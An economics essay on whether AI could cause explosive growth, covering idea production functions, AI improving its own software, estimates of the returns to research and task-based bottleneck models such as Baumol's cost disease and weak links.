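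Automating research could still cause a burst of growth. Suppose productivity is growing by 1 percent a year and AI suddenly increases research effort tenfold. Productivity growth jumps to 10 percent, then falls below 4 percent within ten years and returns to 1 percent after 56 years. By then productivity has roughly quadrupled. If the human workforce grows by 1 percent a year, automating all research permanently raises growth in output per person from about 0.5 to 0.9 percent a year.

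Charles Jones reaches a similar condition in a simpler model, where people make goods without capital and machines take over a growing fraction of research tasks. Growth explodes once that fraction reaches β. If β is two thirds, as in Jones's example, automating two thirds of research tasks is enough. But Jones considers a β of about 3 roughly right for the whole economy, and in that case even automating all research would not be enough. Jones also notes that microscopes, computers and DNA sequencing machines have automated parts of research for a century, yet US growth has not sped up, although it might have slowed without them.

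### Automating production as well

The result changes if machines also take over the production of goods. In the simplest models of automation, α is the share of production tasks that machines do, weighted by each task's importance. As α rises, each gain in productivity leads to more new capital, more output and therefore more research.

| Share of production that machines do (α) | λ/((1−α)·β), with λ = 1 and β = 3.1 |
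|---|---|
| 33% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.65 |
| 68% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 3.2 |

The threshold is about 68 percent, roughly twice capital's present share of income. This assumes that more output from machines can fairly easily make up for a shortage of human work. If the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks, the threshold is higher.

When machines do everything, α is 1 and growth accelerates no matter how large β is. The economy can grow just by building more machines, so it can keep spending more on research, and each discovery makes the machines more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production would change growth dramatically even if humans still did the research.

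But accelerating growth can take a long time to become explosive. A fully automated economy might, for example, save 25 percent of its output, produce $0.33 a year per dollar of capital, and lose 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. If productivity initially grows by 1 percent a year and β is 3.1, total growth starts at about 4 percent a year and takes roughly half a century to pass 30 percent. Cheap machine workers or a sudden increase in research effort would shorten the wait considerably.

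In the equations for full automation, output becomes infinite on a definite date, which economists call a singularity. Charles Jones points out that this assumes there is always a better idea to find. If there is a best possible technology, AI researchers reach it in finite time. Productivity then stops rising, and the economy grows at a constant rate by building more machines.

### Feedback between different kinds of research

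A single β for the whole economy hides the difference between chips, at 0.2, and corn, at up to 7.2. The difference matters because AI researchers run on chips. The calculation that gave 0.48 assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of AI research, but better chips and software would make that research cheaper. For each 1 percent gain in productivity, research effort has to rise by 3.1 percent to keep growth steady, and higher output pays for a rise of only 1.5 percent. Growth would hold steady if the cost of research also fell by 1.6 percent with each such gain, and would accelerate if it fell by more. Computing prices have fallen much faster than this, by about a quarter a year, while productivity has risen by 1 or 2 percent a year. But human researchers and rising budgets produced much of that fall, so it does not prove that AI research could sustain such a decline.

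Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build these links into a model with several research sectors and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and their discoveries can then speed up research in the first. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A sector with a high β can still contribute to accelerating growth if others keep making its research more productive.

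Davidson and colleagues then ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this outcome if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

The 5 percent is far below the 68 percent in the simpler calculation because software research has its own feedback loop, in which AI improves AI. The six-year figure therefore depends heavily on whether software keeps improving as fast as recent trends suggest once AI does all the research. It is also a poor guide to how large the economy would become, since a real economy would run into some limit that the equations leave out. The simulation shows that an economy with a high average β could still have explosive growth if the sectors where ideas are easiest to find are also the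 ones that supply AI researchers.

### Mathematics and laboratory science in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case so far of AI doing research on a large scale. In mid-2025, the best AI systems matched the world's top high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

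The work was also cheap. In October OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, although 90 of the problems are among the 500 that AI systems rank highest in mathematics. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. At those prices, the supply of mathematical research depends much more on computing budgets than on the number of mathematicians.

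But a proof does not raise productivity until somebody finds a use for it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which is used throughout engineering, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. Aaronson still expects some of the new ideas to become useful once people understand them, because mathematics eventually advances the rest of science and technology. That could take years, during which the results would not raise GDP.

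Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A model can produce a proof by reasoning alone, and a computer can often check it. Drug researchers have to wait for cells, animals and patients to respond to a treatment, and materials researchers have to make samples and test how they wear. Benjamin Jones raised this problem in his review of Davidson's report. Any set of facts fits an unlimited number of theories, so choosing between them requires new facts, and the experiments that produce those facts take time. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait many years for the result.

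How much this matters depends on how researchers spend their time. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three for analysis and design and seven for laboratory tests and clinical trials. AI that did the analysis and design instantly would make the project only 1.4 times as fast. It could help more by picking better candidates, so that fewer trials failed, or by replacing some experiments with simulations. Laboratories could also run more trials at once, though they would need more equipment and patients. Drug research was becoming harder before AI could help. According to Bloom and colleagues' working paper, the number of new drugs per unit of research effort halved about every 20 years between 1970 and 2015.

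Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that we measure each field's "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much faster research would go if the thinking improved and nothing else did. These returns are probably close to their highest in pure mathematics, where a proof needs little except thought. They are much lower for a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, no matter how quickly AI can analyse the results.

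## AI that improves AI

Researchers do most AI research on computers and can often test a change quickly. If AI systems take over this work, each improvement also makes the systems doing the research better or more numerous. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would bring about an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI progress so fast that years of advances happen in months or less.

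### One turn of the loop

The loop has four steps:

1. AI systems write code and run experiments to find improvements.
2. The developer builds the successful changes into the next system, which is more capable or cheaper to run.
3. The new system goes to work on research. If it is more capable, it can do more of the tasks. If it is cheaper, the same chips can run more copies of it.
4. This larger or better workforce finds further improvements, and the cycle starts again.

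AI systems have become very good at experiments with a clear goal. With each model release, Anthropic asks the new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

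Deciding what to try is harder. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The increase shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because the test only included moments when they had gone wrong.

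Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run enough AI to do the work of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate is based on the chips generating about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI system using about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. It assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI stops using those chips to serve customers.

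### Software, chip designs and factories

AI could improve the software that runs on existing chips, the design of new chips, or the factories and power plants needed to make and run more of them. These feedback loops differ most in how long one cycle takes, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

AI can improve software fastest, because a company can put a better program to work almost immediately. An AI system can rewrite the tools and instructions around it in seconds, although Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the way a model learns takes months, and a single training run can last three months or more.

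A better chip design helps only after a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them, which usually takes years. But the returns to chip research are high. Bloom and colleagues found a β of 0.2 for chips, which makes λ/β equal to 5. Each doubling of chip performance would double the AI workforce, and the next doubling would need only 15 percent more research.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what could happen if AI did all the research on faster computers. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. Ord points out that this works only if the time needed to make each new generation of chips can shrink towards zero. If it always took at least a year, and each generation was twice as fast as the last, speed would double at most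 once a year.

Expanding chip production is even slower. A new factory takes about two years to build, and Ord estimates that developing a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits takes decades. Software could therefore improve a great deal before the hardware loops complete one cycle.

### When better software pays for more research

The idea production function can describe this software loop if A stands for the efficiency of AI software instead of the productivity of the whole economy. With a fixed stock of chips, C, the AI research workforce is R = C·A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Growth in efficiency is then

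(dA/dt)/A = θ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ/β > 1. If the ratio is below 1, automating the research causes only a temporary burst of faster progress.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects earlier estimates by Ege Erdil's group, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Davidson and Daniel Eth.

| Field | Researchers | λ/β | Range |
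|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil's group, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson, 2025 | – | 1–4 |

Tadepalli adds an estimate of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Each year, the computing needed for a fixed task has been falling by a factor of about 2.5, while the staff of leading AI laboratories has been growing by a factor of about 2.4. The estimate is the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors, 0.92/0.86.

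All these figures are far above the 0.32 for the economy as a whole. Most of the ranges also include values below 1, so it is unclear whether progress would speed up or slow down.

How far the ratio exceeds 1 also matters. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast and software is several hundred times as efficient. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas most models assume λ is at most 1. With λ = 1 and the same ratio, the tenfold speedup takes nearly two years.

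With Tadepalli's 1.07 and λ = 1, it takes more than seven years, and software has to become about two quadrillion times as efficient along the way. Software efficiency would probably reach a limit long before that. So a ratio only slightly above 1 meets the condition without causing much of an explosion, apart from the initial jump when AI takes over the research.

### Why the estimates are uncertain

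Nobody has good data on research effort. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. If that field grew at a different rate, the ratio is wrong.

Progress is also hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 10 a year. Most studies of λ/β look at the computing needed to train a model, but the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the computing needed to run them. These studies also tend to leave out improvements made after the initial training, so the true ratio could be higher.

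However, the data come from years when developers were using more and more chips. Some software improvements help large models much more than small ones. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that is right, some of the apparent progress in software depended on extra computing and would slow without it. But researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models only because they expected to have the chips.

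Tadepalli also argues that a single ratio is not enough, because AI has to become both more capable and more efficient. It has to do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold back progress. But as it takes on more tasks, the same chips have to cover all of them, so they also have to run more AI researchers.

Tadepalli estimates progress in capability using a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. Tadepalli estimates the ratio for capability, which also has to exceed 1, at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

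Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations that vary the inputs, though Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency is usually the limiting factor, since its ratio is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. The software explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency, but it happens in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

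### Whether experiments would run out of chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI systems doing research would need chips for experiments as well as for running themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products, and nearly all the rest for experiments. A company with millions of AI systems doing research but the same number of chips might have far more ideas than it could test.

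Suppose that research effort, R, depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, so that R is the square root of their product. If computing is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 41 percent. Fixed computing therefore halves the effective λ/β, and the highest central estimate in the table falls from 1.89 to 0.95. If labour cannot replace computing at all, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are fully in use.

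One reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If it halves that amount, researchers can run twice as many experiments, which would cancel the penalty in this example. But this works only if experiments can stay the same size. Chan and colleagues note that, according to the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, better software reduces the computing needed for training and research to the same degree, so it does not remove the bottleneck.

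Researchers can already use small models to predict some of the behaviour of much larger ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. It could also choose experiments more carefully or find improvements that require no experiments. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed, because researchers do not know how often results from small models hold for large ones.

Estimates of how much extra labour would help vary widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain in staff productivity about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough.

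Besides improving their software, developers can buy more chips with the revenue and investment that better AI brings in. But the supply of chips and power grows only as fast as the hardware loops allow.

The time each turn of the loop takes also limits how fast AI can improve. If each turn makes AI twice as good and takes three months, AI improves 16-fold in a year. At one month per turn, it improves about 4,000-fold. Progress speeds up as the turns get shorter, but once they can't get any shorter, growth settles at a steady rate unless the percentage gain per turn keeps rising. Ord considers this pattern plausible and expects growth to level off later, as AI approaches the limits of its hardware, algorithms or training data. If he is right, AI could improve extremely fast for a while without heading towards the infinite values in the simpler equations.

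### How much AI research AI does now

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and research tools, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what happens if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Engineers who used to spend half their time coding could then at most double their code output, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase suggests that the other work is not a strict bottleneck, or that engineers now write more code for each useful result.

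Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. METR (2026) had considered an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing, and because people struggle to estimate such gains accurately.

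In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, according to which Claude "leads" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. In February the figure was below 1 percent. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company calculated it:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July, including work logs and Slack messages.
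2. It sorted them into 378 detailed categories and, as Tadepalli reports, weighted each by the staff time spent on it.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much they used AI.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

"Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The measure depends on Claude's own ratings, and Anthropic has not published the list of tasks. It also counts hours of work rather than contributions to progress, so if people keep the most important decisions, 26 percent of the work could account for a much smaller share of the progress.

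METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

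*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, progress without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raised the pace by a further 60 percent. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

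AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI improving AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. The speedup roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

The pace can also pick up without the loop becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by 15 percent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Even if productivity had quadrupled over about the last 16 points, which they think is too high an estimate, the gain would be only 9 percent per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

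That conclusion depends on two uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that λ/β is 1. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would be about 8 percent, and the 9 percent would exceed it. The gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, it would be 19 percent per point.

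### From better AI to higher GDP

Even a true intelligence explosion would not automatically cause explosive economic growth. AI is a small part of the economy, and GDP statistics weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose that AI services make up 1 percent of GDP, and that in one year the quantity sold rises tenfold while the price falls to a tenth. Spending on AI stays the same, and AI adds only about 2.3 percentage points to growth. At that pace, AI services would have to make up about 11 percent of GDP to produce 30 percent growth on their own.

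AI therefore has to take over a much larger share of what people pay for, or lead to discoveries that make other industries more productive. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve its own software, from "broad" ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities alone can sustain the loop. AI might become superhuman at software and mathematics while improving slowly at work where success is harder to judge.

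Ord argues that even if efficiency gains let developers run a million times as many copies of a system, those copies may not be able to do work that the original could not learn. Extra computing may not help much with training AI to do work whose results developers cannot reliably score. New abilities could still spread from narrow fields to broad ones, for example if AI researchers found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

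AI companies will eventually depend on growth elsewhere. If spending on AI started at 1 percent of GDP and tripled every year while the rest of the economy stood still, it would equal the whole of GDP in a little over four years. Long before then, investors would need returns from customers whose incomes had grown. A software explosion could happen inside a few data centres, but a much larger one would need chip factories and power plants from the wider economy.

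## How tasks left to people limit growth

An AI boom would depend on factories, power plants and customers in an economy where people still do much of the work. In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained that when some industries improve much faster than others, their products become cheap. People do not buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices, so a growing share of spending goes to the slow industries, and their pace of improvement comes to dominate the economy's growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

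Suppose half of all workers make goods and half care for the elderly, and people always want the two in equal amounts. If factories become ten times as productive, the economy needs only 9 percent of its workers to make goods, and the rest can provide care. It then produces 82 percent more of both. If factory productivity rises tenfold again, output goes up by only another 9 percent, because few factory workers are left to move into care. Over the two increases, goods fall from half of all spending to 1 percent.

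Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They noted that computers had become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants had become only modestly more efficient, yet economic growth did not speed up. They suggested that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

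### The weak-link calculation

A weak link is a task that stays slow or costly and so limits the output of the whole process. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. Its other parts, however good, could not make up for that. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes the example from Charles Jones.

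Economists describe weak links with a production function that combines tasks. With two groups of tasks, it is

Y = (a·M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

M is the amount of work done on tasks that machines will take over, and H is the amount done on tasks that stay with people. Both start at 1, so output, Y, also starts at 1. The share of spending that initially goes to the tasks machines will take over is a. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If σ is above 1, more of one kind can make up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, both are essential.

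The formula becomes simple when σ is 0.5:

Y = 1/(a/M + (1−a)/H)

If machines make the first group of tasks unlimited and free, a/M falls to zero. H is still 1, so output rises to 1/(1−a). This doubles output if machines automate half of all tasks and raises it tenfold if they automate 90 percent. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 7 percent a year in the first case and 26 percent in the second. After that, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Bottlenecks therefore cap the level of output, but growth could still be explosive for a decade if machines quickly automate nearly all tasks.

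The cap also assumes that nobody does more of the remaining tasks than before. If all the displaced workers and equipment moved to those tasks and were just as productive there, H would rise to 1/(1−a) and output to 1/(1−a)². Automating nine tenths of tasks would then raise output a hundredfold, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example. Output in a real economy would probably fall between these two cases, since an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician and some people would stop working.

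For other values of σ, the cap without such moves is (1/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows how many times its original size output could reach.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Charles Jones (2026) uses this logic in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* to argue that AI could well speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide which calculations to run. In a talk with the same title, Jones pointed out that software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make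 the country just 2 percent richer. This result corresponds to σ = 0.5 in the table.

According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates in the published essay that replacing all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. That figure corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, the same automation would double GDP.

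Such estimates also omit what displaced office workers could produce in other jobs. Suppose cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each account for a third of the economy, and σ is 0.3. Making cognitive work free would raise output by 19 percent. If all the cognitive workers then moved to physical work, doubling the amount done, the total rise would be 48 percent.

### Evidence on how easily tasks replace one another

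Much depends on σ, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) infer from indirect evidence in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Many studies have estimated how easily capital replaces labour in general. One review of these argues for an average elasticity of 0.3, while two other studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ between tasks. When wages rise, firms buy more machines for tasks that are already automated, and they also automate some new tasks. The estimates include both responses, whereas σ applies to a fixed division of tasks. Jones and Tonetti choose a σ of 0.3. If the highest estimates are right, σ could be 0.5 or more, which would make the cap on output much higher.

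They also look at the share of business income that goes to computers. It rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became more abundant. The decline is therefore good evidence that σ is below 1, but it does not show how far below. The figures also predate most of the recent spending on AI.

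Both kinds of evidence come from economies where machines improved gradually and people remained necessary for many tasks. This evidence is a weaker guide to an economy where most tasks become almost free within a few years, because firms would then have much stronger reasons to reorganise their work.

### Steady growth with nearly everything automated

Aghion and colleagues wanted to explain how two centuries of automation could fit with the steady growth of the twentieth century. In one version of their model, firms automate the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The same number of workers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks and gets more of each done. In the long run, output grows at a rate of

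g = x/(1−σ)

where x is the fraction of remaining tasks that firms automate each year. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.4 percent of them a year produces growth of 2 percent.

This can continue indefinitely, even as the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero. In their simulation, machine-made output becomes so cheap that capital's share of income settles at about a third. Labour earns the rest because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. So an economy could automate almost everything without a visible change in its growth rate. By the same formula, for the economy to grow 20 percent a year, firms would have to automate about 14 percent of the remaining tasks every year and build enough machines to do them.

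Growth can still take off in this model if machines take over every task in production or research. But when σ is below 1, even a small set of tasks that only people can do prevents this.

The same limit applies within research. At a σ of 0.3, automating 2 percent of the remaining research tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2.9 percent a year. With returns to research of 0.32, the estimate for the whole US economy, that adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI research could face this limit too. If AI systems lack the "taste" to choose promising ideas, running more of them is less useful unless the number of human researchers also grows.

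Aghion and colleagues add that if AI speeds up discovery so much that every invention soon becomes obsolete, companies will earn little from the part of research that people still have to do, and may stop paying for it. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) find a milder effect in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. In their model, AI at first encourages companies to attempt more radical inventions, but under some conditions further automation pushes them towards smaller improvements. Even then, overall progress can keep speeding up, because inventions arrive more often.

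### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti used US history to estimate how quickly the weak links might disappear. Their method has four main steps:

1. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks that an industry has needed since at least 1950 and that people could in principle do.
2. They asked it to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in different years.
3. They combined the results with official figures on productivity and on the incomes of workers and owners of capital. This gave them an estimate of how fast machines and people improve at the tasks they do.
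4. They put these rates into a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

Across private business, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. In the computer industry, the rate was about 4 percent.

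A firm replaces a worker when a machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves much faster than a person would. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth, even if existing kinds of machines had improved as fast as they did.

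These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation happened. If it was only half as fast, the 3.6 points fall to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They find this plausible because machines are often good at things people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking.

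They simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are just 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. In newer results that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent in 2040.

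In the fast scenario, if machines can eventually do every essential task, output becomes infinite before 2060, and growth passes 30 percent a year on the way. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. In the slow scenario, whether machines can ever do those last tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years.

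The fast version starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates illustrate how weak links slow an acceleration and are not forecasts.

The slow version is also less secure than its smooth path suggests. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between growth and automation with a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Otherwise it approaches

g = Φ·n/(1−Φ)

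where n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent a year. They estimate Φ at 2.06 for the fast version and 0.95 for the slow one. With 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, but so slowly that it is still 2.5 percent in 2075. If Φ were 0.90, the final rate would be only 9 percent, and a value slightly above 1 would have no final rate at all. The historical data cannot distinguish between these values with any confidence.

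### Ways around the bottleneck

One reply to these models is that σ could be higher when firms redesign a whole process instead of automating it task by task. Travel companies, for instance, let customers book online instead of automating each of a travel agent's tasks. Jones and Tonetti account for such changes without raising σ. They treat working the soil by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a GPS-guided tractor as different procedures for the same task, and a new procedure makes machines more productive at that task. For a growth forecast, how often redesigns remove the last step that needs a person matters more than whether economists describe them as higher σ or as faster automation.

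In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out the incentive to remove bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas raise the productivity of machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, the tasks left to people would take up more and more spending, so a machine that could do them would be extremely valuable, and companies would aim their research at those tasks.

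This incentive is not new, though. Teaching and nursing have long been expensive, yet schools and hospitals still need teachers and nurses. The incentive will work better in future only if AI makes automating these tasks easier as well as more profitable.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that companies can increase by investing in AI. These workers would make up for the slow growth of the human workforce. AI could also help people do bottleneck tasks faster without replacing them, whereas the model assumes that either a machine or a person does each task. Coey has not built a model with these features, so it is unclear how much they would speed up growth.

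In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links limit growth but expects the human ones to disappear. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably do some tasks for at least several more decades, such as caring for patients with dementia, rewiring renovated buildings or teaching kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and therefore predicts explosive growth by 2040. Other things, such as the energy supply, would still limit growth, but the value of σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

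This forecast depends on general-purpose robots that match a typical worker by around the end of the decade. Bayesian Investor bases it partly on how quickly AI has improved at cognitive tasks, and assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. That assumption is the least certain step, because robots need hardware as well as software. Counting only the tasks that growth "requires" also leaves out work that people may keep paying for. A robot factory can expand without kindergarten teachers, but if parents keep paying people to teach their children, that work remains part of GDP and could become a large part as everything else gets cheaper.

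Bottlenecks also matter less if automation is fast enough. This is why growth in GATE becomes explosive well before full automation, and why Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model can reach a singularity despite weak links. But automation would have to be far faster than in the past. To automate nine tenths of the tasks people do today within ten years, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining ones every year. Reaching nine tenths would take about 135 years at the average pace in private business since 1950, and nearly 60 at the computer industry's pace. AI has recently advanced very fast in mathematics and programming, but a decade of 26 percent growth would require similar speed in hospitals, schools and building sites.

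## Adoption, physical inputs and what GDP measures

A capable AI system raises GDP only if firms put it to work, customers pay for what it helps to produce, and statisticians record the result. Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. They can even produce it in an undergraduate textbook model by letting capital replace labour. They doubt that the real economy meets the conditions such models take for granted. For growth to exceed 10 percent a year within 10 to 15 years, they argue, all of the following must hold:

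1. Automation is fast and spreads through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
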